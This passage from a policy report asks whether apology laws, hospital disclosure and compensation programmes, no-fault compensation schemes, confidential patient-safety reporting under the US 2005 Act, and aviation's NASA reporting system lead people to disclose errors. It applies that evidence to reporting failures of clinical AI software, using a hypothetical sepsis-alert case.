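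It is harder to establish whether damages claims have deterred applicants. Leniency applications fell between 2015 and 2020, which fits the theory, but Competition Law Insight points out that they also fell outside Europe, where the directive didn't apply. Courts in most EU countries rarely awarded cartel damages until about two years before that article appeared, and applications recovered over those two years. The article quotes the OECD's conclusion that other factors had probably contributed to the decline. A fall in applications could also mean there were fewer cartels to report.

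The Hungarian approach would be difficult to copy for AI failures. A cartel has several guilty members, and each may fear that another will confess first. The others can also pay the damages that the reporter escapes. In the hospital's case, the provider is the only other company that could pay. If the hospital's own threshold caused most of the harm, and its liability were reduced in return for a report, either the provider would pay for the hospital's mistake or the patient would not be fully compensated.

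## Do apology laws and compensation programmes make clinicians more open?

The United States has tried two ways of making it less risky for clinicians to be open with injured patients. Apology laws keep some of what a clinician says to an injured patient out of court. Compensation programmes commit a hospital to investigate an injury, explain it and, if the care was at fault, offer money without waiting for a lawsuit. Researchers have studied both, but they have mostly measured claims and payments rather than how open clinicians are with patients.

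### What an apology law protects

Massachusetts passed the first apology law in 1986 and Texas the second in 1999. *The Failure of “Sorry”* (McMichael, 2019) counts 39 adoptions between 1999 and 2015, counting the District of Columbia as a state. Most of the laws apply only to healthcare, but *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) lists six states, including California, Florida and Texas, whose laws cover every industry. In most other places, these laws would not help a law firm or warehouse that harmed someone with an AI system.

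Most apology laws protect sympathy but not admissions of fault. In Virginia, a patient can't use a doctor's condolences or apology as an admission of liability, but can use a statement of fault. Georgia's law also protects an admission of a mistake. McMichael counts only five states with laws as broad as Georgia's, beginning with Colorado in 2003.

If the nurse in the sepsis case told the patient's family, "I'm so sorry. I overrode the alert, and I should have called the doctor," a Virginia court would probably exclude the first sentence and admit the second. In Georgia, the nurse would have a good argument for excluding both. In either state, the family would know about the alert, and their lawyer could ask the hospital for the software's logs. Connecticut's law, which Ho and Liu treat as typical, would not cover the nurse's written report to the safety office, because it covers only statements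 to the patient, a relative or a representative.

Clinicians can't be expected to work out at the bedside which statements an apology law protects, since even judges have disagreed about whether such laws cover admissions of fault. McMichael describes an Ohio surgeon who said, after a patient's death, that he had nicked an artery and took full responsibility. Ohio's law protected apologies without mentioning fault, and in 2011 an appeals court held that it didn't cover the surgeon's admission. In 2017, in a different case, the state's supreme court held that an apology protected by the same law could include an acknowledgement of substandard care. A Utah court found that some of the statements in a single case were protected and others were not.

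Mastroianni and colleagues (2010), in *The Flaws in State 'Apology' and 'Disclosure' Laws*, object that most of the laws leave out what patients most want to know: what happened and why. McMichael quotes their warning that sympathy without an explanation may seem insincere and provoke a patient instead of calming them. It is also hard to explain an error without touching on responsibility for it. A clinician who understands a sympathy-only law may therefore say "I'm sorry this happened" and stop, which would satisfy the statute without telling the family or any other hospital about the threshold.

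### From protection to fewer lawsuits

Legislators hoped that apology laws would reduce litigation. For that to happen, clinicians must know about the law, trust it and therefore apologise more often, and the apologies must make patients less likely to sue or more willing to settle.

There is reasonable evidence that patients respond to apologies. McMichael reviews experiments in which people imagined themselves as injured patients and were less inclined to seek legal advice if the doctor took responsibility. In one survey, about 30% of respondents said a full apology and explanation could have prevented them from suing. In another, 24% of those who had filed claims said they did so when they realised that their doctors had not been completely honest, and the same share cited a need for money. The surveys rely on people's accounts of their own motives, and participants in the experiments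 gave up no real compensation by forgoing an imagined lawsuit, but the results are consistent.

A survey published in 2003, cited by Ho and Liu, also suggests that hospitals were holding back. In it, 92% of hospital risk managers said they would explain a mistake, 68% said they would apologise, and only 33% said they would accept responsibility. Fear of lawsuits would produce this pattern, but so would embarrassment or real doubt about who was to blame.

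The effect of state apology laws is less clear. In *“Sorry” Is Never Enough*, McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) examined claims from a national malpractice insurer that covered about 90% of American doctors in one specialty. The insurer supplied the data on condition that neither it nor the specialty be named. The data included claims that ended without payment, which make up more than half of all claims but don't appear in public databases. Vanderbilt University's *Apology laws don't help doctors avoid malpractice payouts* (2017), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that there were 3,517 claims from 2004 to 2011 and that three-quarters of the doctors were surgeons.

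Many states adopted apology laws during those years, so the researchers could compare doctors' claims with and without a law in force. The published study concentrated on the sympathy-only laws. These laws didn't substantially change the chance of a claim or the average payment for doctors who regularly performed surgery. For other doctors, the number of claims didn't change, but according to a Vanderbilt summary on Newswise, each claim was 46% more likely to become a lawsuit, and payments more than doubled.

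McMichael and his co-authors attribute the difference to what patients already know. A patient with a surgical sponge left inside them can tell that somebody made a mistake. A patient whose illness gets worse usually can't tell bad luck from an overlooked symptom unless the doctor apologises. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient can still look for other evidence. Ho and Liu had raised the same possibility in their theoretical model. If doctor and patient know equally well what happened, an apology law should reduce lawsuits, but if only the doctor knows, the law could increase them.

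This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the results perfectly. If apologies were alerting patients who had suspected nothing, the total number of claims should have risen. Instead, the total stayed the same, but more of the claims were lawsuits and fewer were informal demands. It seems more likely that apologies made patients who already had suspicions surer of them. Surgeons and non-surgeons also differ in other ways. McMichael notes that non-surgeons may treat the same patient for years, so they may apologise differently or at a different stage.

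AI failures will often be hidden. In the sepsis case, the family sees a patient with an infection get worse, as sometimes happens. They cannot tell from the bedside that software flagged the patient at 7 p.m. or that the hospital had raised its threshold in March. Even a protected apology could therefore make the hospital more likely to pay damages than staying silent would, and this difference is the gap between q and p in the reporting inequality. If the family already knew about the override and had hired a lawyer, an apology would reveal much less and might well save the hospital money.

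### Heart attacks and defensive medicine

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or procedures mainly to avoid being sued. If apology laws made doctors feel safer from lawsuits, doctors should practise less of it. McMichael tested this using about 1.65 million hospital stays for heart attacks between 1999 and 2011. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in states that passed a law with the change in other states over the same period, so that nationwide trends cancel out. If an outcome rises from 10 to 50 in a state with a new law and from 20 to 40 in a state without one, the method attributes 20 points of the 40-point rise to the law.

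Apology laws had no reliable effect on whether patients received surgery or another intensive treatment, or on the estimated cost of their care. But patients stayed in hospital about 3% longer after a state passed any apology law, and roughly 4.5% to 6% longer after it passed one that also protected admissions of fault. On an average stay of 5.3 days, the estimates range from 2.6 to 7.5 extra hours. The death rate, which averaged 6.8%, rose by 0.2 percentage points, or by 0.4 points under the broader laws. McMichael concludes that apology laws increase defensive medicine without helping patients.

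That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The longer stays survived several statistical checks, but the rise in deaths was significant only at the loosest conventional threshold, and estimates for the broader laws depend on five states. A few extra hours in hospital are also an indirect sign of a doctor's fear of lawsuits. The argument holds only if doctors notice that apologies have made lawsuits more likely, keep patients longer in response, and still carry on apologising. McMichael suggests that they kept apologising because of favourable publicity or a new expectation that doctors should apologise. This could be right, but the hospital records contain no information about apologies. The study is better read as failing to find the promised benefit than as proving that apology laws increase deaths.

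### Why another database gives a different answer

Ho and Liu reached a more favourable view of the laws using the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register of malpractice payments made on behalf of individual practitioners. They analysed 225,319 payments for injuries since 1991, again comparing states before and after they passed a law. The number of paid claims rose by 14% to 15%. This rise could reflect faster settlements rather than a failure of the laws, because the register records a case only after someone has paid.

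For example, suppose 100 patients injured in 2006 will eventually receive payments whether or not their state has an apology law. By 2009, 60 of them have been paid without the law and 69 with it. The register shows a 15% increase, although no additional patients have sued. To check for this kind of effect, Ho and Liu looked at four states that had passed laws before 2002, where slow cases had more time to finish. The increase was much smaller for older injuries and might have been zero or negative in the long run. For insignificant injuries, which usually settle quickly, paid claims fell by about 17%.

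The most serious cases settled 19% to 20% faster under apology laws, and payments in those cases fell by roughly $55,000 to $73,000. A companion study, Ho and Liu's *What's an Apology Worth?*, found that average payments across all cases fell by $32,342, or 12.8%. Ho and Liu think this figure probably understates the value of an apology, because any unintended effects of the laws would push payments up.

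Some of the disagreement with McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi comes from what each dataset leaves out. Ho and Liu have no data on failed claims, so they can't tell whether an apology law led more patients to file lawsuits and lose them. The insurer's data include those claims but cover only one specialty, which may be unusual. Ho and Liu also combine surgeons, other doctors, dentists and nurses, so a benefit in one group could hide a harm in another. The average payment can also rise without any patient receiving more, if a law persuades patients with small claims not to sue.

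These differences don't explain everything. Ho and Liu found that payments fell especially far in cases about a failure to diagnose, where patients often wouldn't know that the doctor had made a mistake. If apologies mainly harm doctors by revealing hidden errors, payments should have risen in those cases. Ho and Liu had expected apologies to matter more where patients were unsure how well the doctor had performed, because an apology shows good intentions. The two research teams therefore predict opposite effects for much the same cases, and each has supporting data.

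Results for laws that protect admissions of fault are even less settled. Ho and Liu found no statistically significant difference between these broader laws and the narrower kind, which isn't surprising because only five states had the broader kind. In an early draft of *Sorry is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2016), broader laws raised non-surgeons' risk of a lawsuit by 75% of the national average but lowered the average payment by $65,000, mainly because more claims ended with no payment. A draft's estimates deserve less weight than published ones, but this pattern would make sense if patients learned of errors from apologies and then struggled to prove them without using the apologies as evidence.

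### Did anyone apologise?

None of these statewide studies measured disclosure. Ho and Liu say they didn't observe apologies and assumed the laws produced more of them. According to Vanderbilt's summary, the researchers could not know how many doctors had apologised. If doctors ignored the laws, a study would find no effect on claims even if apologies work very well. An effect on claims wouldn't show whether doctors said more, said the same things with less risk, or offered the kind of brief sympathy that Mastroianni and colleagues criticise.

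According to the 2016 draft, the insurer's data included incidents that doctors had reported voluntarily before any patient asked for money. The researchers left these reports out because they were voluntary, which was sensible in a study of claims. But an increase in such reports after a state passed an apology law would have been useful evidence on whether legal protection makes doctors more forthcoming. It would not have shown that they told their patients, since doctors have their own reasons to notify an insurer early.

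The studies give legislators little basis for expecting an apology law to increase AI incident reporting. They show mixed effects on claims and don't measure what clinicians tell patients, let alone whether they report incidents to the software's provider. England goes further by requiring healthcare organisations to apologise after serious harm, but *How does law and policy support providers of NHS healthcare in England* (2026) finds that staff may still feel discouraged from apologising.

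### Programmes that investigate and pay

A hospital can also adopt a communication-and-resolution programme, which sets out in advance how it will respond when a patient is injured. The hospital promptly tells the patient that something has gone wrong, investigates, and explains what it found. If its care fell short, it apologises and offers compensation. If it believes the care was reasonable, it explains why and defends any lawsuit. The patient usually keeps the right to sue until they accept a settlement.

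The best-known programme began at the University of Michigan Health System in 2001. In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared the health system's claims before and after the change. New claims fell 36%, from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell 65%, from 2.1 to 0.75. McMichael adds that the average cost of a lawsuit fell from just over $400,000 to just over $225,000. The health system's chief risk officer told Relias Media (*Will patient sue if you apologize?*) that open claims and lawsuits had fallen from 260 in 2001 to about 100.

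The Michigan health system achieved these results before the state passed an apology law in 2011, so it didn't need one to be candid. But a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the programme. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge that malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during the later part of their study. Ho and Liu point out that a hospital that starts such a programme may have unusually energetic managers who are changing other things too.

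Massachusetts provided a better test. In *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs*, Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) compared liability trends at two academic centres and two of their community hospitals, which had adopted a programme called CARe, with trends at similar hospitals that had not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four hospitals, and no hospital's liability trends got worse. The study found no significant change in its other outcomes, including how long claims took to resolve.

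This is a much smaller benefit than Michigan reported, but these hospitals told patients about their mistakes and offered to pay for some of them without the surge in lawsuits that many had feared. Four hospitals is a small sample, and the study can't rule out modest effects in either direction. All four had also chosen to take part, so a reluctant hospital forced to copy the programme might not do as well.

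*Outcomes in Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason for Optimism About Communication-and-Resolution Programs* (Mello et al., 2017) follows cases in the same programme from 2013 to 2015. About 91% of the events didn't meet the criteria for compensation, and only 5% led to a claim or lawsuit. The median payment was $75,000. The hospitals generally followed the programme's steps, which include talking to the patient, so this study comes closer to measuring candour than the apology-law studies do. The low costs need careful interpretation because the hospitals and their insurers decided which events deserved payment, and patients may have made few claims either because they were satisfied with the explanation or because they didn't know enough to challenge it.

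The most direct evidence on reporting comes from a programme at the University of Illinois. *The "Seven Pillars" Response to Patient Safety Incidents* (Lambert and colleagues, 2016) found that incident reports from staff nearly doubled after the hospital introduced the programme, while claims fell by half. Since a safer hospital should have had fewer incidents to report, the increase probably reflects greater willingness to report them. However, the study covers only one hospital, and the programme combined new reporting procedures, investigations, support for staff, and early offers of compensation. We therefore can't tell which of these led staff to report more, and reassurance about liability may not have been the main reason.

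Unlike apology laws, these programmes teach clinicians how to have the disclosure conversation, help them prepare for it, and establish what happened before they have to explain it. McMichael, who regards apology laws as a failure, still recommends disclosure programmes and advises doctors not to apologise without training. A nurse who apologises without help, before an investigation, may blame an override that investigators later find reasonable, or may leave out the change in threshold because nobody has yet connected it to the injury.

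Michigan also had the advantage of employing its doctors and insuring itself, so the institution that paid for the programme kept the savings from avoided lawsuits. In many hospitals, doctors have separate insurers, each with its own lawyers and view of who was at fault. An AI provider adds another company and another insurer. If a hospital offers the sepsis patient $500,000 and then asks the provider for half, the provider may answer that the hospital's threshold caused the injury and that the hospital didn't consult it about the payment. A programme for AI incidents would need an agreement on investigation and cost-sharing before any patient was harmed, probably in the software contract.

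Individual clinicians can still lose by cooperating. US law requires a report to the National Practitioner Data Bank when someone pays a malpractice claim on behalf of a licensed practitioner, and hospitals check the Data Bank when they hire. Ho and Liu describe how institutions avoid this through the "corporate shield", where the institution pays and the practitioner's name is removed from the record. An earlier study they cite estimated that about 20% of payments go unreported for this reason. The practice may encourage doctors to speak, but it also removes information that a future employer might need.

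### Countries where clinicians have less to fear

If liability were the main obstacle, doctors should be more open in countries where patients rarely sue. Canadian doctors face far fewer malpractice claims than American ones. Gallagher and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors in Canada and in the American states of Washington and Missouri for *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients*.

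American and Canadian doctors gave similar answers. Overall, 98% supported telling patients about serious errors, but 74% thought it would be very difficult, and 58% said they had done so at least once. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, Canadian doctors were somewhat more supportive, with odds about 1.4 times those of Americans. Doctors who thought a lawsuit likely were no less supportive of disclosure than those who thought it unlikely. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that the culture of medicine may be a bigger barrier to disclosure than the malpractice system.

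In a companion paper, *Choosing Your Words Carefully*, the same team asked the doctors what they would say in specific situations. Only 42% would state explicitly that an error had occurred, and 19% wouldn't volunteer anything about its cause. When the error was one the patient would easily notice, 51% would call it an error, compared with 32% when it was less apparent. The reporting inequality predicts that doctors will be less open about errors patients are less likely to discover, because silence carries less risk when p is low, but shame would produce the same pattern.

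A large difference in the risk of a lawsuit came with only a small difference in doctors' attitudes, which makes it hard to argue that reducing liability would be enough to make them more open. But the comparison doesn't show that liability is unimportant. Patients in Canada can also sue, so the survey compares a higher risk of a lawsuit with a lower one, and Canadian doctors still answer to hospitals and professional regulators. Doctors may also be less open in practice than they said they would be.

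New Zealand has gone much further than Canada. Since 1974 a public scheme has compensated people for accidental injuries, including many caused by medical treatment, and in return they generally can't sue for compensatory damages. Claimants don't have to prove negligence. The sepsis patient would apply to the scheme for treatment costs and a share of any lost earnings, and would gain nothing financially by proving that the nurse or hospital had been careless.

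Until a reform in 2005, however, New Zealand's compensation rules still exposed clinicians to some risk of blame. One route to compensation required a finding of "medical error", which in practice meant negligence, and the agency that ran the scheme had to report such findings to the disciplinary authorities. A doctor who helped a patient with a claim could therefore help to start an investigation into their own work. Parliament replaced that test with a broader one, "treatment injury", which doesn't require fault. Clinicians still face complaints to an independent commissioner and possible disciplinary proceedings. They have good reasons to be open, including a patient's legal right to information about their care, but they still have some reasons to stay silent even though most lawsuits have ended.

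Since 1992, Denmark has compensated injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence. Under one of its main tests, patients qualify if an experienced specialist would have acted differently and so avoided the injury. Assessors still have to judge the care, but they do so to decide on compensation rather than punishment, and a separate system handles complaints against clinicians. A nurse can help a patient apply for compensation without giving the patient's lawyer material for a negligence suit.

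Neither country introduced its scheme in a way that isolates the effect on openness. Each applied it nationally, leaving no comparable hospitals under the old rules, and each has its own professional culture and regulators. After more than a decade of no-fault compensation, Denmark passed a patient-safety law, in force from 2004, that required clinicians to report adverse events and protected them from discipline based on their reports. Danish legislators evidently thought that paying patients without blaming clinicians would not by itself produce the reports they wanted.

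## Do confidential and penalty-free reporting schemes bring in more reports?

Denmark's 2004 law required clinicians to report adverse events and protected them when they did. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports but doesn't require them. A hospital may send accounts of its errors to an approved outside body, and if it follows the rules, injured patients and licensing boards mostly can't obtain those accounts. The Act doesn't reduce the hospital's liability. Aviation authorities have instead offered pilots relief from penalties, beginning in the 1960s.

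### How a report becomes protected

The Act grew out of *To Err Is Human*, an Institute of Medicine report that estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year and attributed most errors to faulty systems rather than reckless individuals. Hospitals had little reason to share information about those systems while a patient's lawyer could demand it.

To use the Act, a hospital makes a contract with a patient safety organisation (PSO), which collects and analyses safety reports. eCFR's *Patient Safety Organizations and Patient Safety Work Product* (2008), the official online text of the federal rule, allows a PSO to be a public or private body but not a health insurer or a regulator. (The rule calls hospitals and clinicians "providers", but in this report a provider is the company that supplies the AI.) The hospital then sets up a "patient safety evaluation system", which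 usually means a restricted database and the people who review what goes into it. Staff enter a document prepared for the PSO, and the hospital records the date. From then on the document is "patient safety work product", as long as it could help improve care. The hospital can withdraw the document before sending it to the PSO, but the document then loses its protection.

Work product can include incident reports, data, root-cause analyses and spoken statements. Opponents can't obtain it through a subpoena or discovery, courts can't admit it as evidence, and a nursing board can't use it in a disciplinary hearing. There is a narrow exception for criminal cases, which applies only if a judge first examines the material in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

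Unlike attorney-client privilege, this protection still applies after most kinds of sharing, including accidental sharing. A PSO can study a report, remove the names and share the lesson with other hospitals without exposing the hospital that sent the report.

The Act doesn't protect medical records, billing information or other original records, or anything that exists separately from the evaluation system. Sending a copy of such a record to a PSO doesn't change its status. The Act also doesn't excuse a hospital from making reports that other laws require. Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), the health department's explanation of the rule, tells hospitals to meet those duties with unprotected information.

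In the sepsis case, the patient's lawyer could therefore still get the software's logs, the patient's chart and the minutes of the March meeting, and could question the nurse under oath. But the nurse's report might be protected if the nurse wrote it for the PSO.

It is less clear that the hospital could safely send the report to the software's provider. If a product is regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the rule lets hospitals share work product about it with a company that must report to the FDA about that product. That would cover sepsis software sold as a regulated medical device, but hospitals also use prediction tools that the FDA has never reviewed. To share a report about one of those tools, the hospital could get written permission from every clinician and organisation identified in the report, or remove all identifying details. The standard method for removing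 them takes out all dates except the year, so the provider might not be able to tell which version of its model had failed.

### Kentucky and Florida

Courts have disagreed about whether the Act covers a nurse's report, the document other hospitals would learn most from. In Kentucky, Luvetta Goff died of complications from elective spine surgery at a university hospital. The hospital's doctors said a surgical nurse filed a report through the evaluation system that day. Goff's estate requested the report, and an appeals court held that the Act protected only the passages in which the hospital examined its own conduct.

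Kentucky's supreme court thought this too narrow, because the Act can also protect the data behind an analysis. But the estate still won the dispute over the report. State regulations require hospitals to keep incident investigation reports (Scott, 2014, *Tibbs v. Bunnell*), and the court treated the nurse's report as one of these ordinary hospital records, which the Act does not protect, no matter where the hospital stores them.

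Horty Springer's *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016) describes how the same court later retreated from part of *Tibbs*, noting that *Tibbs* was only a plurality opinion. Hospitals could now protect documents prepared solely for a PSO and keep other material in the same system, but they still had to satisfy state reporting rules.

The court applied this distinction in December 2025 in *Baptist Healthcare System v. Kitchen*, a case about a patient's fall. The hospital had written both an incident report and a root-cause analysis. Stites & Harbison's *Kentucky Supreme Court Clarifies Privilege for Hospital Incident Reports* says the court unanimously protected the whole analysis, including its facts, even if the patient couldn't find those facts anywhere else. The court ordered the hospital to hand over the incident report because, according to Jackson Kelly's *Kentucky Supreme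 Court Peer Review Privilege Decision re Hospital Root Cause Analysis* (2026), staff had prepared it at the time of the fall under hospital policies meant to satisfy state rules.

Kentucky law therefore protects the later analysis of an incident but not the first account of it. A hospital that understands this may tell nurses to write "alert at 7 p.m., overridden, see chart" and save the explanation for the inquiry. That could work well if the inquiry happens, but otherwise nobody records why the nurse distrusted the alert.

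Florida's voters had gone further in 2004 by amending the state constitution to give patients a right to see hospital records. According to Justia's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), Amendment 7 covers records of any "adverse medical incident", including incidents involving other patients. The definition includes near misses because it covers conduct that "could have caused injury".

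The family of Marie Charles, a patient, relied on this right in a malpractice suit. Horty Springer's *Charles v. S. Baptist Hosp. of Fla., Inc* (2017) reports the court's ruling that the hospital couldn't defeat Amendment 7 by labelling its records as work product and sending them to a PSO. WUSF (2017) quotes the majority as writing that Congress didn't intend the federal Act "to act as a shield to providers". Two justices objected that the court shouldn't have ruled, because the family and the hospital had settled. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, as Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected* reports.

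The sepsis patient's lawyer would have quite different prospects in the two states.

| Could the lawyer obtain it? | Kentucky, after *Kitchen* | Florida state courts, after *Charles* |
|---|---|---|
| Software logs and medical record | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse's report from that night | Yes, if state rules required the hospital to keep it | Yes |
| Root-cause analysis written for the PSO | No | Probably |
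| Report of the near miss in May | Probably | Yes |

Other courts have given hospitals more protection. An Illinois appeals court protected a pharmacy's incident reports in 2012. In 2024, in *In re BayCare Medical Group*, the federal appeals court that covers Florida rejected the view that a document is protected only if its sole purpose is reporting to a PSO. A Florida hospital may therefore get a different answer in federal court than in state court.

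Some hospitals helped provoke the narrower rulings. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS clarifies Patient Safety Quality Improvement Act requirements* describes hospitals that prepared records to meet outside obligations, destroyed the originals, and claimed the remaining copies were work product. Federal guidance rejected this practice in 2016. Hall Render (2016) notes that regulators keep access to the information they need for oversight. The guidance was sensible, but it left hospitals to decide at the outset which purpose each document served, and a nurse reporting at the end of a shift may have no purpose in mind beyond telling somebody.

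### Do hospitals use the protection?

Many confidential and penalty-free schemes do bring in more reports. The US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) surveyed a random sample of 600 hospitals in 2018 and received 474 replies. Its report, *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), estimates that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization (PSO). Nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable, and 80% said its feedback had helped them prevent further events. One PSO had warned its members about a malfunctioning medical device, and hospitals that use the same sepsis software would want similar warnings.

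Of the hospitals that had joined, 83% called the legal protections a very important reason for joining, and 94% said the same of the chance to improve safety. This suggests that legal protection attracts hospitals, but they answered after joining, and few would have admitted that safety mattered less to them than protection. The survey can't show how many reports they would have shared without the Act.

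Some hospitals in the programme use the protection to discuss incidents rather than to file reports. PSOs hold confidential meetings, called safe tables, where members talk about what went wrong. One PSO told the inspectors that its membership had quadrupled since it began holding them, and that members who hesitated to submit reports would still speak at a meeting. A nurse can share much of what she knows in a conversation, but it leaves little record for anyone to count or search later.

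The programme has done much worse at national learning. Congress wanted PSOs to send data to a Network of Patient Safety Databases, so that patterns too weak for one hospital to notice might show up across hundreds. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) reports that only three PSOs contributed data in 2022. The network received 200,110 reports that year, while one PSO told the inspectors it collects 500,000.

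Mistrust of the law explains part of this. Some hospitals feared that the health department would see their reports and punish them, although a contractor removes identifying details before the data reach the network. Others said state inspectors had asked for protected documents. In the 2019 survey, uncertainty about the protections was a factor for nearly three-quarters of the hospitals that had stayed out, and one PSO said some Florida hospitals weren't reporting because of it. The 2025 inspection relied on interviews with five PSOs and four hospitals, so it is better evidence of what worries hospitals have than of how common those worries are.

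But other obstacles were at least as common. Of the hospitals that had stayed out, 97% thought the programme duplicated other safety work, 87% cited the workload, and 61% weren't familiar with it. Hospitals may have to report the same event several times. One PSO explained that its hospitals already send data on patients' falls to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Those data are for adjusting payments and don't help prevent falls, so staff have to collect a second set for the PSO. The national network also accepts only one standard format, which about half of the PSOs working with hospitals use. Experts told the inspectors that the network's analyses were too general to be much help.

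Patients' advocates made the opposite complaint, telling the inspectors that a hospital might report an event to a PSO solely to keep it from the patient's family. The inspectors didn't establish whether this happens. They also noted that most of the PSOs they interviewed don't accept reports from patients.

### Harm that hospital staff never record

A PSO can receive only what somebody in the hospital has written down. To find out how much harm hospitals record, OIG's reviewers examined the care of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. They identified 299 harm events and asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had captured 35% of the 266 events on which they replied and missed 49%. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the other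 16% had been captured.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) attributes many of the omissions to narrow definitions of harm. Staff didn't regard 46% of the missed events as harm, and tended to see them as known complications or expected side effects. Recording the event wasn't standard practice at the hospital in roughly one in six missed cases. A further 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying illness, according to Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026), written by a hospital improvement consultant.

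HHS OIG's previous study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events. Hospitals seem to have improved since then, but the earlier figure covered only incident reporting systems, while the new one also counts other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals most often caught the recent events by reviewing medical records or through real-time monitoring. Staff may therefore be writing few more reports than before, while other methods find more of the harm.

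The stated reasons suggest that fear of lawsuits wasn't the cause, but they don't rule it out. Hospitals answered in 2023 about patients treated in 2018, and an administrator is unlikely to tell a federal inspector that the staff kept quiet to avoid a claim. A hospital that expected a lawsuit would also want to call an injury a "known complication." Hospitals were no more likely to record serious harm than temporary harm, but this doesn't settle the question. Fear might suppress reports of serious injuries in particular, but those injuries are also harder to overlook, and the two effects could cancel out.

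According to Lean Blog, futility explains more than fear does about why staff don't report: they learn that a report changes nothing and stop reporting. Follow-up was poor. Of 48 recorded events with enough information to judge, hospitals investigated 17, and 11 of those led to improvements. Staff therefore had grounds for feeling that reports were futile, but the figures don't show that this feeling stopped them from reporting. The most common explanation for not reporting an event was that staff hadn't seen it as harm.

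Hospitals were even less likely to share events voluntarily with outside groups for learning. They did so for seven of the 266 events (under 3%), even though most of the sampled hospitals said they worked with a PSO.

Staff as well as families can miss AI failures. The ward may put the June patient's kidney failure down to the infection, and a nurse hired in May wouldn't know that the threshold had changed. A stronger privilege won't bring in reports of failures that staff mistake for the disease. Reviewing a random sample of overridden and missing alerts might reveal them, even if no one was willing to admit an error.

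American policymakers have nonetheless looked to existing PSOs to collect AI reports. In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden told the health department to work with PSOs on identifying clinical errors caused by AI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That September the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-led group, published voluntary guidance that encourages hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially to suggested recipients that include PSOs.

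A hospital that follows this advice gets the benefit of an existing legal privilege, but also the programme's weaknesses. The median PSO working with hospitals in 2023 served 47 of them, so the forty other hospitals with the same sepsis software could easily be spread across several PSOs that don't pool their data. The forms may also classify events poorly. One PSO said in the 2019 inspection that up to 80% of the events it received ended up in the category "other". Unless a form asks for the model's version and the alert threshold, a report of the June case could be filed as delayed treatment and never linked to the software.

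HHS OIG records that by March 2026 the agency running the programme had clarified how data in the national network is secured and how it may be used. The agency had not yet carried out the recommendations to align the programme with other safety work or to use newer technology to collect more data. The clarification may reassure some hospitals, but workload and format remain barriers.

### What the near-collision amnesty showed

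Aviation offers a more direct test of whether people report more when they don't expect to be punished. At the start of 1968, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, promised immunity to pilots and air traffic controllers who reported near mid-air collisions. It received more than 2,000 reports that year, far more than before. Reports fell again after the FAA withdrew the immunity in the early 1970s.

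Traffic was growing, but not nearly fast enough to explain the jump in reports, and a real increase in danger wouldn't have ended when the immunity did. Most likely, many near collisions had been going unreported, and the promise of immunity led people to report them. But the FAA was also running a special study and publicly asking for reports, which may explain some of the increase. That appeal ended too, which may explain some of the later drop in reports.

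A crash in December 1974 showed how dangerous the missing reports could be. A TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and struck a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

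The FAA responded in 1975 with a reporting programme that promised limited immunity, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System still runs, with FAA funding.

### How the NASA system works

Suppose a pilot misreads an altitude and climbs above the level a controller assigned. The pilot sends NASA a report describing what happened and why. The form includes an identification strip with the pilot's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts may use to phone and clarify the account. They then date-stamp the strip and return it to the pilot, keeping no record of who wrote the report. They also remove identifying details from the report before adding it to a public database.

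If the FAA discovers the altitude mistake in some other way, it can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. That finding goes on the pilot's record. But the FAA won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot can produce the stamped strip and meets the other conditions:

- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.
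- The violation was inadvertent and didn't reveal a lack of competence.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.

A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the report itself to punish anyone. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of those, with names, to the authorities that investigate them.

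This design avoids the main problem in the reporting inequality, that a report usually makes the reporter more likely to have to pay. A pilot's report to NASA doesn't alert the FAA, so the chance of getting caught stays about the same, and the penalty is smaller if the pilot is caught. Since a report takes only a little time, filing one is worthwhile even when the chance of detection is tiny. The 2005 Act gives a hospital no comparable reward, because it only keeps a report from harming the hospital, which is just as safe if it writes nothing.

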